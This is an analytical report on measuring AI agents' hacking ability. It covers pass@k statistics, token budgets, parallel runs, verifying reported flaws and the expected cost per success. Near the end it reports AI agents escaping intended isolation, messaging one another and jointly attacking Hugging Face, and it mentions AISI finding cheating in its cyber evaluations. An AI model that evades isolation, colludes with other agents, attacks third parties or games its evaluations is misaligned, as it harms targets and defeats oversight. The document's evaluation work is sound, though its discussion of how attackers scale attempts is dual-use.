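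A result with no successes most needs a confidence interval, because readers can easily take it to mean "the model cannot do it". The upper limit after n failures is the value of *p* at which n failures in a row would have only a small chance of happening. If that chance is set at 5%, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 26% for ten failures. The table's two-sided convention uses 2.5%, which gives 31%. The 5% threshold is easy to defend here, because with no successes only the upper limit is in question. For larger n, it gives a limit of roughly 3/n.

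An evaluator needs 59 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that *p*, the chance that a single run succeeds, is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Hundreds of runs of a cyber range are expensive at AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per run. But an attacker may be able to afford more attempts than the evaluator made. If *p* is 3%, there is about a 74% chance that ten test runs will all fail and the evaluator will report no successes. An attacker who then makes 100 attempts on a target that resets has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

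A perfect record also leaves the true success rate uncertain. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore rules out mediocre reliability, but it doesn't show whether the agent always succeeds or succeeds nine times in ten.

A single genuine success proves that a model can carry out an attack on a given target, however wide the confidence interval around its success rate, but no number of failures proves that it can't. The claim "first to solve" was therefore well supported from the first complete run, while the strength of "could not complete" always depends on the number of runs.

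### The choice of k in published evaluations

Developers have not agreed on a value of k. In 2025 OpenAI reported its o3 model's results on hacking exercises at k = 12, while Anthropic used k = 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task in each run would score 5% on that task at k = 1, 46% at k = 12 and 79% at k = 30. To score 50%, it would need to succeed in 5.6% of runs at k = 12, but only 2.3% at k = 30. Comparing one company's pass@12 with another's pass@30 therefore tends to favor the agent with more attempts, apart from any differences between the tasks.

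Very high scores are even harder to interpret without k. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed a score of 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. That could mean that every attempt succeeded or that every task was solved at least once, which are very different results. On a hypothetical benchmark of 50 tasks, an agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would solve all 50 about 94% of the time if it had 30 attempts at each.

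Irregular reported both kinds of figure for GPT-6 Astra. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the model had an average success rate of 59% and succeeded at least once on nine. If all ten carry equal weight, its average on those nine was about 66%, so it failed about a third of the time even on scenarios it had solved at least once. On a set of 22 shorter challenges, Irregular reported that the model solved 20 at least once.

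GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 shorter challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt in two of the three domains, network attacks and vulnerability research, so both unsolved challenges and all the failed attempts must belong to the third, evasion. Its average success rate in evasion was 52%, practically the same as the 51% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That lack of improvement may matter more than the total to an attacker who expects a monitored network. Irregular's write-up does not give the number of attempts per challenge, so readers can't tell which k "at least once" refers to. It also counts 86 of 226 challenges in another set, FrontierCyber, as solved, again without the number of attempts.

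Unlike pass@k, AISI's time horizons require a high success rate. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which AISI estimates that a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The same runs would give a longer horizon at a 50% threshold, and a still longer one at 5%. The choice of threshold may affect the horizon's growth rate less than its length. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds.

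This measure also breaks down when nearly every run succeeds. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap, so the tests could not show how long tasks must be before its reliability starts to fall. AISI's error bars for it are therefore very large on the upper side. AISI calculated them by resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, which is better than resampling the runs alone because a different selection of long tasks could also have changed the result.

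### Which measure fits which claim

The best argument for pass@k is that attackers can keep trying, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has to allow for that. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, an attacker who runs it 30 times against a copy of a program on their own machine has a 79% chance of at least one success, as calculated above. Reporting only the 5% could make a serious capability look negligible.

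Opponents can reply that the 79% figure doesn't apply to a live target that permits only one attempt, where the chance of success is still 5%. Someone who reads "79%" as "works four times out of five" greatly overestimates the agent's reliability.

The disagreement largely disappears once the claim includes how many attempts the attacker can make. Pass@k underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who can make more than k independent attempts and overestimates it for one who can make fewer. It is therefore not, in general, an upper bound on the danger, since an attacker with a resettable target can make more than 12 or 30 attempts. Likewise, pass@1 is the right figure for a single attempt, but it is not automatically more accurate than pass@k.

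Pass@k also becomes less informative as agents improve. With 30 attempts, an agent that succeeds on 20% of runs and one that succeeds on 90% both score close to 100%, although they would perform very differently against a target that gives them one chance. Pass@1 separates the strongest agents better. A large k is more useful for weak agents because it gives earlier warning of a new ability. Agents that succeed on 0.1% and 5% of runs would both probably fail a single attempt, but their chances of at least one success in 30 attempts are 3% and 79%.

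Small samples give especially imprecise estimates of pass^k. If an attacker needed to get through three separate networks just like Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 would be compatible with any chance from about 40% to 100% of getting through all three.

Researchers who publish the number of successes and attempts for each task don't have to choose one metric. Readers can use the counts to calculate pass@1, pass^k, and pass@k for k up to the number of runs, and to see how the successes are spread across the tasks.

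### What a report has to state

Besides those counts, readers need to know how the evaluator decided when to stop. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent until its first success, then estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is 30%, this estimate averages 52%, because lucky early successes weigh heavily. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but a report that uses such a rule should describe it.

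An evaluation report should identify the checkpoint, the software around the model, the state of its safeguards and the token budget for each run, since AISI has found that raising the budget changes the measured capability. It should list the runs that the evaluator left out and explain why. It should also say where the agent started, what access it had, which defences the target lacked and what counted as success. Someone should also check that the successes were real, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

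In the April result on The Last Ones, an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It had been directed to attack and already given access to a small network with no active defenders. The result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% for an attacker with one attempt at an identical network. With ten fresh attempts, the attacker would have at least an even chance of succeeding at least once.

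## One long run or many separate runs

Any measured success rate applies to a particular token budget. An operator with 50 million tokens could use them all on one run or divide them among ten runs of 5 million each. Researchers call it serial scaling when extra computation goes into one longer run, and parallel scaling when it goes into several separate runs.

The better choice depends on why runs fail. If an agent runs out of budget while following a promising route, more tokens would let it finish, whereas a new run would have to repeat all the work. Other runs fail because the agent picks the wrong program to attack early on and keeps attacking it. Extra tokens then mostly go toward attacking the same program, but a new run starts without a record of the earlier attempt and may choose a different one.

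Suppose an attack takes 5 million tokens to carry out, and the agent picks a route that works in 30% of runs and never leaves a wrong one in the rest. With a total of 50 million tokens, one long run succeeds 30% of the time, while ten runs of 5 million succeed at least once 97% of the time. Twenty runs of 2.5 million never succeed, because none has enough tokens to finish. The best split in this example is as many runs as possible with enough tokens each to complete the attack, but an operator seldom knows in advance how many tokens that takes.

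Real agents sometimes abandon a wrong route, so whether one long run is better than many separate runs depends on how the chance of success changes the longer a run goes without succeeding. If the chance of succeeding within the next million tokens stays the same, one run of ten million tokens is as good as ten runs of one million, since both are ten tries at the same odds. The long run is better if the chance rises as the agent learns about the target, and the separate runs are better if it falls because the agent is running out of ideas.

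### What longer runs gain on hacking tasks

Evaluators usually cap the length of a run to keep tests affordable. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular raised the caps on some of their private hacking tasks, to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used software that compresses the older parts of the run's record, and Irregular did something similar.

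The agents needed more than 10 million tokens, and up to 50 million, to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. Their success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. Older models levelled off earlier, while those released in November 2025 kept improving with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. In a later summary, AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

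These results show that a short test can miss real ability, but not that one long run is the best use of the tokens. AISI illustrates the danger of small budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget would also allow 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. If every task had a 5% chance of being solved in each short run, the 25 runs would solve 72% of the tasks. But if the agent always solved the same tasks, they would still solve only 5%. A curve of average success against token budget is compatible with either case.

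It is similarly unclear whether the late solutions required long runs. Suppose a model fails a task in ten runs of 10 million tokens each, then solves it in a longer run. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per run. At that rate, five more of the shorter runs, which together use as many tokens as one run of 50 million, would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Only a comparison using the same total number of tokens can show whether the longer run was necessary.

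AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them. It expects extra turns to become wasteful at some point, because they only prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or committed to a fruitless approach.

The case for long runs is stronger on cyber ranges, where an agent must complete many steps in order and each new run starts at step one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the budget, and the researchers saw no plateau.

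### The same budget, divided differently

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one long run with many separate runs at equal totals. Five of its seven benchmarks cover software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and the other two are AISI's set of 71 CTFs and The Last Ones. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, each of six models made five runs per task with automatic feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. The cyber results came from earlier tests, also with five runs per task.

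Long token budgets still help on the cyber tasks. All ten models tested on the CTFs were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and so were three of the five models tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two, the oldest and the newest, had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

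McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed total budget equally among one, two, five or ten parallel runs. A task counted as solved if at least one run solved it within its share of the budget. The table gives averages across the six models at each benchmark's largest total budget, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

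| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

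Dividing the budget helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, which McFadyen and colleagues call stateless. The model answers without tools, so even a small share of the budget is enough for a proper attempt. On the three benchmarks they call stateful, the agent works with tools in an environment that keeps its files and changes. It may need millions of tokens to make progress, and below the budgets in the last column, ten short runs were no better than one long one.

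"Stateful" here refers to what the environment keeps during a single run. Each run was independent of the others, whereas on a live login page a failed attempt can lock the account for the next one. The small gains on these benchmarks therefore reflect how much work an attempt requires, not the harm a failed attempt does to later ones.

Both cyber benchmarks are stateful by the same definition, but McFadyen and colleagues left them out of the parallel comparison. The closest substitute is probably TerminalBench, where agents also work through a command line and the gain was about six points. That is a weak basis for predicting the gain in hacking. Fresh starts might help more on a network with several possible ways in than on a programming task with one correct repair, but they might help less when an attack takes a long chain of steps.

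The largest gain in the table may also be too large, because a language model graded the HealthBench answers and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models. Ten runs count as a success if just one scores above the threshold, so one score that is too high can create a false success that low scores elsewhere do not remove. This weakens the argument by McFadyen and colleagues that the errors average out because scores were too high about as often as they were too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the 19-point gain there is much more reliable.

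### Why a fresh start often fails too

How unsuccessful runs ended helps explain the differences. The software stopped a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the agent was told whether each answer was correct, about 31% of runs failed this way and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. These agents were stuck, which seems to be when a new run should help.

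Yet ten runs scored less than three points higher than one run. The comparison somewhat favored the ten runs, because a single run that stopped early left part of its budget unused. Most likely, the gain was small because new runs got stuck on the same tasks. A new run helps only if the agent has a reasonable chance of doing something different and better, and some tasks may have been too hard for the model. On TerminalBench, about 39% of the failed runs with feedback had used up their budget, so some of them might have succeeded if they had run longer.

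On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget among separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer tasks with ten short runs than with one long run at the full budget, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often benefit more from a single long run. A model that can notice a mistake and go back has less need to be restarted. Part of the decline in gains may also occur because a model that solves more tasks in one run leaves fewer for the other runs to solve. The trend is based on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks.

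Studies of older models favoured separate runs more strongly. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared having a model repeatedly revise its answer with having it give ten separate answers. For the same number of tokens, the separate answers included a correct one much more often. However, the models were rereading their own reasoning, whereas a hacking agent gets new information each time it runs a command. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that both approaches helped models judge whether code contained a flaw, but separate attempts scaled better because very long reasoning eventually made single answers worse. This task is closer to hacking but involves no agent acting on a system.

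Results for agents are more mixed. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that parallel runs improved performance, and that varying the runs more improved it further. In tests of ten models, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance stopped improving as runs got longer, while parallel runs often produced a correct result that the agent failed to select. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that separate attempts bring diminishing gains and eventually become impractical, so further progress has to come from more work within each attempt. That is plausible for tasks that short runs almost never solve, but it doesn't rule out making several long attempts.

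### A small open model with $36 of computation

In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested both longer runs and more runs on hacking tasks, using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open model. On three sets of CTFs, raising the maximum number of rounds per run from 10 to 30 and adding runs both increased the share of tasks solved, with diminishing returns. Some agents got stuck repeating the same command, which more rounds couldn't fix. In very long runs, the amount of text the model could read at once also became a limit.

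They then measured how much an attacker could improve the agent with only eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. On 36 test tasks from InterCode CTF, which is based on a high-school competition, the original agent had a success rate of 58% in a single run. The best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

The 58% is a pass@1 score and the improved figure is a pass@k score, so they measure different things. If every task had a success rate of 58%, two runs of the unchanged agent would be expected to solve 82% of the tasks. The tasks varied in difficulty, so the actual gain from a second run was smaller. Even so, the 40% measures how much more an attacker can achieve with a small budget when the target allows repeated attempts, not an increase in what one run can do.

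Besides more runs and more rounds, Wei and colleagues tried revising the agent's instructions after each failure, training the model on its own successful runs, and revising the agent's general workflow. Revising the instructions worked best and beat simple repetition. A pass@k score from identical restarts can therefore underestimate how often an attacker would succeed by changing the agent between runs.

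With more rounds of training, the model did better on single attempts at the tasks it had practised on, but its attempts became more alike and its pass@k at larger k fell. More training can therefore make an agent more reliable while reducing the gain from running it again. The model is old by current standards and most of its test tasks were easy, so the percentages are a poor guide to present agents, but this trade-off doesn't depend on them.

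### When runs stop being independent

All these comparisons assume that separate runs don't affect each other. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that agents can leave traces outside the target, which an evaluator who resets the target may miss.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges with access to the open internet. One agent left messages and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. An agent that started late could therefore benefit from work that wasn't available when earlier agents started.

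The other incident was much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others.

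The usual pass@k estimator doesn't work in such cases because it ignores the order of the runs. Suppose an evaluator records ten runs. The first five fail, but the fifth leaves behind something that helps all of the last five succeed. With five successes in ten runs, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 99.6%, because only one of the 252 possible selections of five runs contains nothing but failures. But the only five runs that started without help all failed.

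Testing runs in isolation can err in the opposite direction, by underestimating an attacker who lets agents share what they learn. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on its first run, and what it leaves behind raises the chance to 20% on the second and 30% on the third. Three connected runs then have about a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 27% for three isolated runs at 10% each.

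Contact between runs can also make them less valuable if it leads them all to make the same mistake. If ten independent runs each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten adopt the same plan, with a 10% chance of working, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 10%.

For agents that learn between attempts, Wei and colleagues replace the standard estimator with the share of tasks solved within the first k attempts, taken in their actual order. This works for one operator's sequence of attempts. It is less useful for a group of agents such as the one in the Hugging Face incident, where an agent that sacrificed its own task to help others would count as a failure. For pass@k, the 1,200 connected agents are closer to one very large run than to 1,200 attempts. To estimate how often such a group would succeed, an evaluator would have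 to run several groups in isolation from one another and let k be the number of groups.

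## Recognising the run that worked

A high pass@k is of little use to an operator who can't tell the successful run from the failures. Somebody attacking a real system usually lacks the answer key that an evaluator has. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success per run and ends every run with an equally confident report of a break-in. Ten runs include at least one success 65% of the time. But if the operator can act on only one report and has to pick it at random, the chance of picking a genuine one is 10%, however many runs there are.

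Choosing the most common answer doesn't identify the successful run when the right answer is rare. Brown and colleagues found many mathematics problems that their models solved in only a small share of 10,000 attempts. Repetition matters most in such cases, so the operator needs a verifier that can judge each run separately.

Wei and colleagues claim that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers", so the gain from repeated runs depends mainly on how varied the runs are. This fairly describes the CTFs in their experiments. In other tasks, whether a perfect verifier exists depends on what the agent says it has achieved.

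### What different kinds of success prove

A captured flag comes closest to a perfect verifier. The challenges in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* use real phones, databases and services, and each has a hidden value, the flag, that the agent can obtain only by reaching the goal, so an invented report fails. But a flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must build a working attack on a known flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. An attacker would count all 226 as successes, but an evaluator measuring a particular skill has to know which route the agent took, and ExploitGym relies on another language model to judge that.

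A stolen password is also easy to test, since it either opens the account or doesn't. But the account may have few privileges or belong to a decoy system, and on a live network defenders can see the test.

When an agent reports a suspected flaw in source code, nothing automatically shows whether the flaw is real. The agent has only argued from reading the code that it can go wrong, and a bad argument can be as fluent as a good one. Even a real mistake may be useless to an attacker. As Irregular notes, the deployed system may never run that code or may never pass it input that an outsider controls. In an AISI exercise on a cloud system, reports based on source code needed a lot of expert checking.

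An agent's report that it has stolen data is moderately hard to check. The operator can open the file and see names and card numbers, but can't easily tell whether they belong to real customers, are left over from software tests or are fakes that the defenders planted. An evaluator can avoid the problem by putting a unique string in the file before the run, but an attacker who hasn't seen the genuine data has nothing to compare the file with.

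### Why more runs don't remove false successes

When a verifier wrongly rejects a genuine success, the operator loses some time and can run the agent again. Wrongly accepting a failure is worse, because later runs can produce false successes too. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of a genuine success and a 1% chance of a false one that passes the check, and the operator stops at the first result that passes. The operator then ends up with a genuine success at most two times in three, however many runs the operator allows, even though the agent's pass@150 is 95%.

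Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. (Stroebl is also an author of the hacking study by Wei and colleagues.) They accepted the first solution that passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a much stricter set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first set but failed the second, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they counted each false success as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with attempts treated as free. Further attempts become riskier because tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the accepted solutions are wrong.

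The programming results depend on stopping at the first accepted answer. An attacker can usually discard an attack that turns out not to work and carry on, so the ceiling applies mainly when the attacker must commit to a result before learning whether it is genuine. Otherwise, false successes only add the work of weeding them out.

### When checking costs more than running

Suppose an operator runs an agent 100 times on a copy of a program, at $2 per run. Five runs report a real flaw, 30 report a flaw that doesn't exist and 65 report nothing. A specialist paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each of the 35 reports, so checking costs $3,500, while the runs cost $200. Each real flaw then costs $740, of which $40 is for computation. At that hourly rate, checking costs more than the runs if each report takes longer than about three and a half minutes.

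A cheaper model that halved the price of a run would save this operator only $100, whereas halving the checking time would save $1,750. Any estimate of the expected cost per success that leaves out checking could therefore be far too low.

An attacker who needs only one flaw has fewer reports to check. Checking them in random order, the attacker needs six on average to find a real one, at a cost of $600. A defender who wants to fix every flaw has to check all 35, and several of the five real reports may describe the same flaw.

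An automatic filter can greatly reduce these costs even if it makes mistakes. Suppose it costs 50 cents per report and rejects 27 of the 30 false reports but also one of the five real ones. The specialist then has seven reports to check, and each confirmed flaw costs about $230 instead of $740. The operator can probably make up for the lost flaw by running the agent a few more times.

### Ethiack's comparison of single and pooled runs

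In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) measured how true and false findings accumulate when the same agent tests a system repeatedly. All but one of them work for Ethiack, which sells security testing. They used three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 known flaws in total, and gave each agent only the application's address and an instruction to find everything. The agents were Claude Code and two open-source testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, which they tried with several language models. Each combination ran three times on a fresh installation of each application, with no memory of earlier runs.

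The researchers scored each of the three runs separately and averaged the scores. They then merged the findings from all three, removed duplicates and scored the result as one campaign. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of its reported flaws that were among the known ones. No agent found every known flaw in a single run, and merging the findings increased recall for every agent.

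The effect of pooling runs on precision depended on the agent. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its recall and stayed comparatively precise. PentAGI with the same model lost so much precision that its pooled result was worse than its average single run on a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. On some targets it was worse even on F1, which weights the two equally.

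Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* helps explain the difference. On one target, 75% of the real flaws PentAGI found turned up in all three runs, while Strix's runs overlapped much less. Suppose an agent reports ten real flaws and five false ones per run, a precision of 67%. If the real flaws are the same every time and the false ones are always new, three runs yield ten real flaws and 15 false ones, and precision falls to 40%. If the real flaws are always new and the false ones are the same, precision rises to 86%. Variation between runs is therefore useful only if it adds real findings faster than mistakes.

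Longer runs can have the same problem. On one of the applications, the number of false findings from Claude Code rose quickly in the second half of its runs, and in at least one run the number of real findings was levelling off at the same time.

The true loss of precision may be smaller than measured. Conde and colleagues counted any finding that was not on their list as false, although it could be a real flaw that nobody had recorded. They revised the list over several rounds of experiments to reduce this problem, but pooling the runs would still accumulate any remaining unlisted flaws along with the actual mistakes. Three runs per combination is also a small sample.

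Ethiack has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells its own testing agent, Hackian. The study leaves Hackian out, but the company's blog posts rank it first. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* concedes that readers should distrust such a claim, and the company has published its targets and scoring method so that others can repeat the test. The finding about pooling is easier to believe than the rankings because it doesn't favour any particular product.

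Newer models show the same split. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* reports results for several 2026 models working inside Hackian, again over three runs. Claude Opus 5 had a precision of about 95%, and pooling its runs raised its F1 from about 80% to 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro found many flaws but also reported many false ones, and pooling lowered its F1.

### Large searches on copied software

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early example of many runs on copied software. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. In each of 100 runs, he gave o3 about 3,300 lines of the relevant code but no tools, so it could read the code but not run it.

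Eight runs found the flaw, 66 concluded that there was none and 28 reported flaws that did not exist. (The figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) A majority vote would have missed the flaw. Heelan could pick out the eight correct reports because he already knew the answer, but anyone else would not have known which reports to trust, and roughly three of every four were false.

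Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines, again 100 times. Only one run found the original flaw, but while reading the other reports he found a similar flaw he had not known about, which became the CVE in his title. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, and admitted that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice what was useful. He wrote in reply to a reader that it would not matter if 99% of a model's output was nonsense, provided some mechanism could filter the nonsense out.

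Anthropic had such a mechanism for its much larger search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, and the search also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that this number makes sense only in hindsight.

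Nobody could have known before the search which run would find the flaw. A single run chosen at random would have cost less than $20 on average and would almost certainly have missed it. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a second search of the same size would still have a 37% chance of missing it. The cost of finding the flaw is therefore much closer to the cost of the whole search than to the cost of one run, although the same spending also produced the other findings.

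The thousand runs also differed from one another. To avoid finding the same flaws repeatedly, Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most promising. Somebody who already knew which file contained the flaw could search far more cheaply. Even then, $50 would be a fair estimate of the cost only if the agent nearly always found the flaw in that file, which one successful run can't establish.

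### Agents that check their own findings

Heelan's experiment is a poor guide to current agents in one respect, because o3 couldn't run the code. According to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an agent now guesses at a flaw, runs code to test the guess and revises it based on the result.

The agents in the OpenBSD search also ran the program to confirm or reject each suspicion, and a final agent then judged whether each report was real and important.

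For one large class of flaws, those in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a tool called AddressSanitizer comes close to the perfect verifier that Wei and colleagues describe. It detects the forbidden access when it happens, so the agent can't pass the check just by claiming to have found a flaw. Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to report 112 such flaws in the Firefox browser, and all 112 proved real. Carlini and colleagues also found no false positives in several hundred runs, costing about $10,000 in total, on the video software FFmpeg.

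Running an attack can also confirm a flaw that a careful reader would dismiss. Carlini and colleagues might have judged one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system harmless, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview built a working attack, which showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code.

The ability is no longer confined to one company's models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, concludes that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and fix flaws in real software without human intervention, and that within months openly available models matched them at finding and confirming flaws. The survey counts an ability only if most of its results hold up, but a human check afterwards doesn't lower the rating, so agents rated as working "without human intervention" may still need their results checked. It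 also reports that quality still ranges from the precision of human experts to large numbers of invalid reports sent to the software's maintainers.

Execution is a much weaker check for flaws that don't make a program do something that is always forbidden. A website that shows one customer's invoice to another may run without error, and only somebody who knows the site's rules can identify the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for such logic flaws, although they think Mythos Preview is good at inferring what a program is supposed to do. A second agent acting as judge helps less if it is the same model and misunderstands the rules in the same way.

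A confirmed crash may also fall well short of what an attacker wants. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack because other defences blocked them. It did build attacks that give more power to someone who already has an account on the machine. Some attacks work only when the computer arranges its memory in a particular way, so the ExploitBench test repeats each attack under several arrangements before counting it, as Cheng and colleagues explain.

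A test on a copy also cannot show that the real target has the same version, settings and defences. The attacker can find that out only by trying the attack on the real target.

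## What a success costs

An operator who needs one success also pays for every failed run before it. Irregular proposes measuring this as expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the operator needs 1/*p* runs on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs at $1 each costs $100 per success.

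Irregular calculated the measure for a leading model on two of its own hacking challenges. One required the agent to exploit a misused encryption scheme, and the other required it to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
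| Network and known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs cost less because they stop when the agent reaches the goal, while failed runs can continue to the limit of 100 rounds in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second. A failed run in the second challenge cost about $42 on average, so failed runs account for about $958 of the $965.

The cost of a success varies widely around the mean. At a success rate of 1.7%, an operator who has spent the mean of $224 still has a 37% chance of having had no success. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 runs, or $667, if the runs are independent. For the second challenge, the same chance would take 71 runs and about $2,850. An operator who makes one run at a time can stop at the first success, which will usually come well before that, but needs to have the full amount available.

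The success rates may also be rough estimates. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs, which is consistent with any *p* from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, a success could then cost from $190 to $38,000. Both success rates and costs per success therefore need to be reported with the number of runs and successes.

### Whether a cheap success means a solved task

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when a slim chance of success translates into a manageable cost, because even attackers with few resources and no state backing can afford $100 or even $1,000. On the first challenge, having a 1.7% success rate rather than certainty costs such an attacker about $220 more.

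This is convincing when the attacker can copy a program and attack it in private, but less so, as Irregular accepts, when a live target allows only a few attempts. Irregular also warns that live defences affect both whether the agent succeeds and what a success costs. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's software may pay more. Irregular therefore wants risk estimates to include a buffer for attackers with better or cheaper methods.

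Prices also change. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting the number of tokens too. But sensitivity to price is also useful. If a new model is no more capable than the old one but 100 times cheaper, an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, which the success rate alone would not show.

### When every run has failed

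If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined because the formula divides by zero, but the money spent still sets a lower limit on it. After n failures in a row, *p* is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If each run cost c, a success therefore costs at least about nc/3, or a third of the total spending. That lower limit is about 67 cents after $2 of failed runs and about $3,300 after $10,000.

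The limit applies only to runs of the same kind. If every run was too short to finish the attack, an evaluator could spend $10,000 on failures and still learn little about the cost of succeeding with longer runs. Irregular also wants the reported sum to include what the evaluator spent on helping the model, such as with tools or human assistance.

Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and how reassuring that is depends on how much it spent trying.

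### How long to let a run continue

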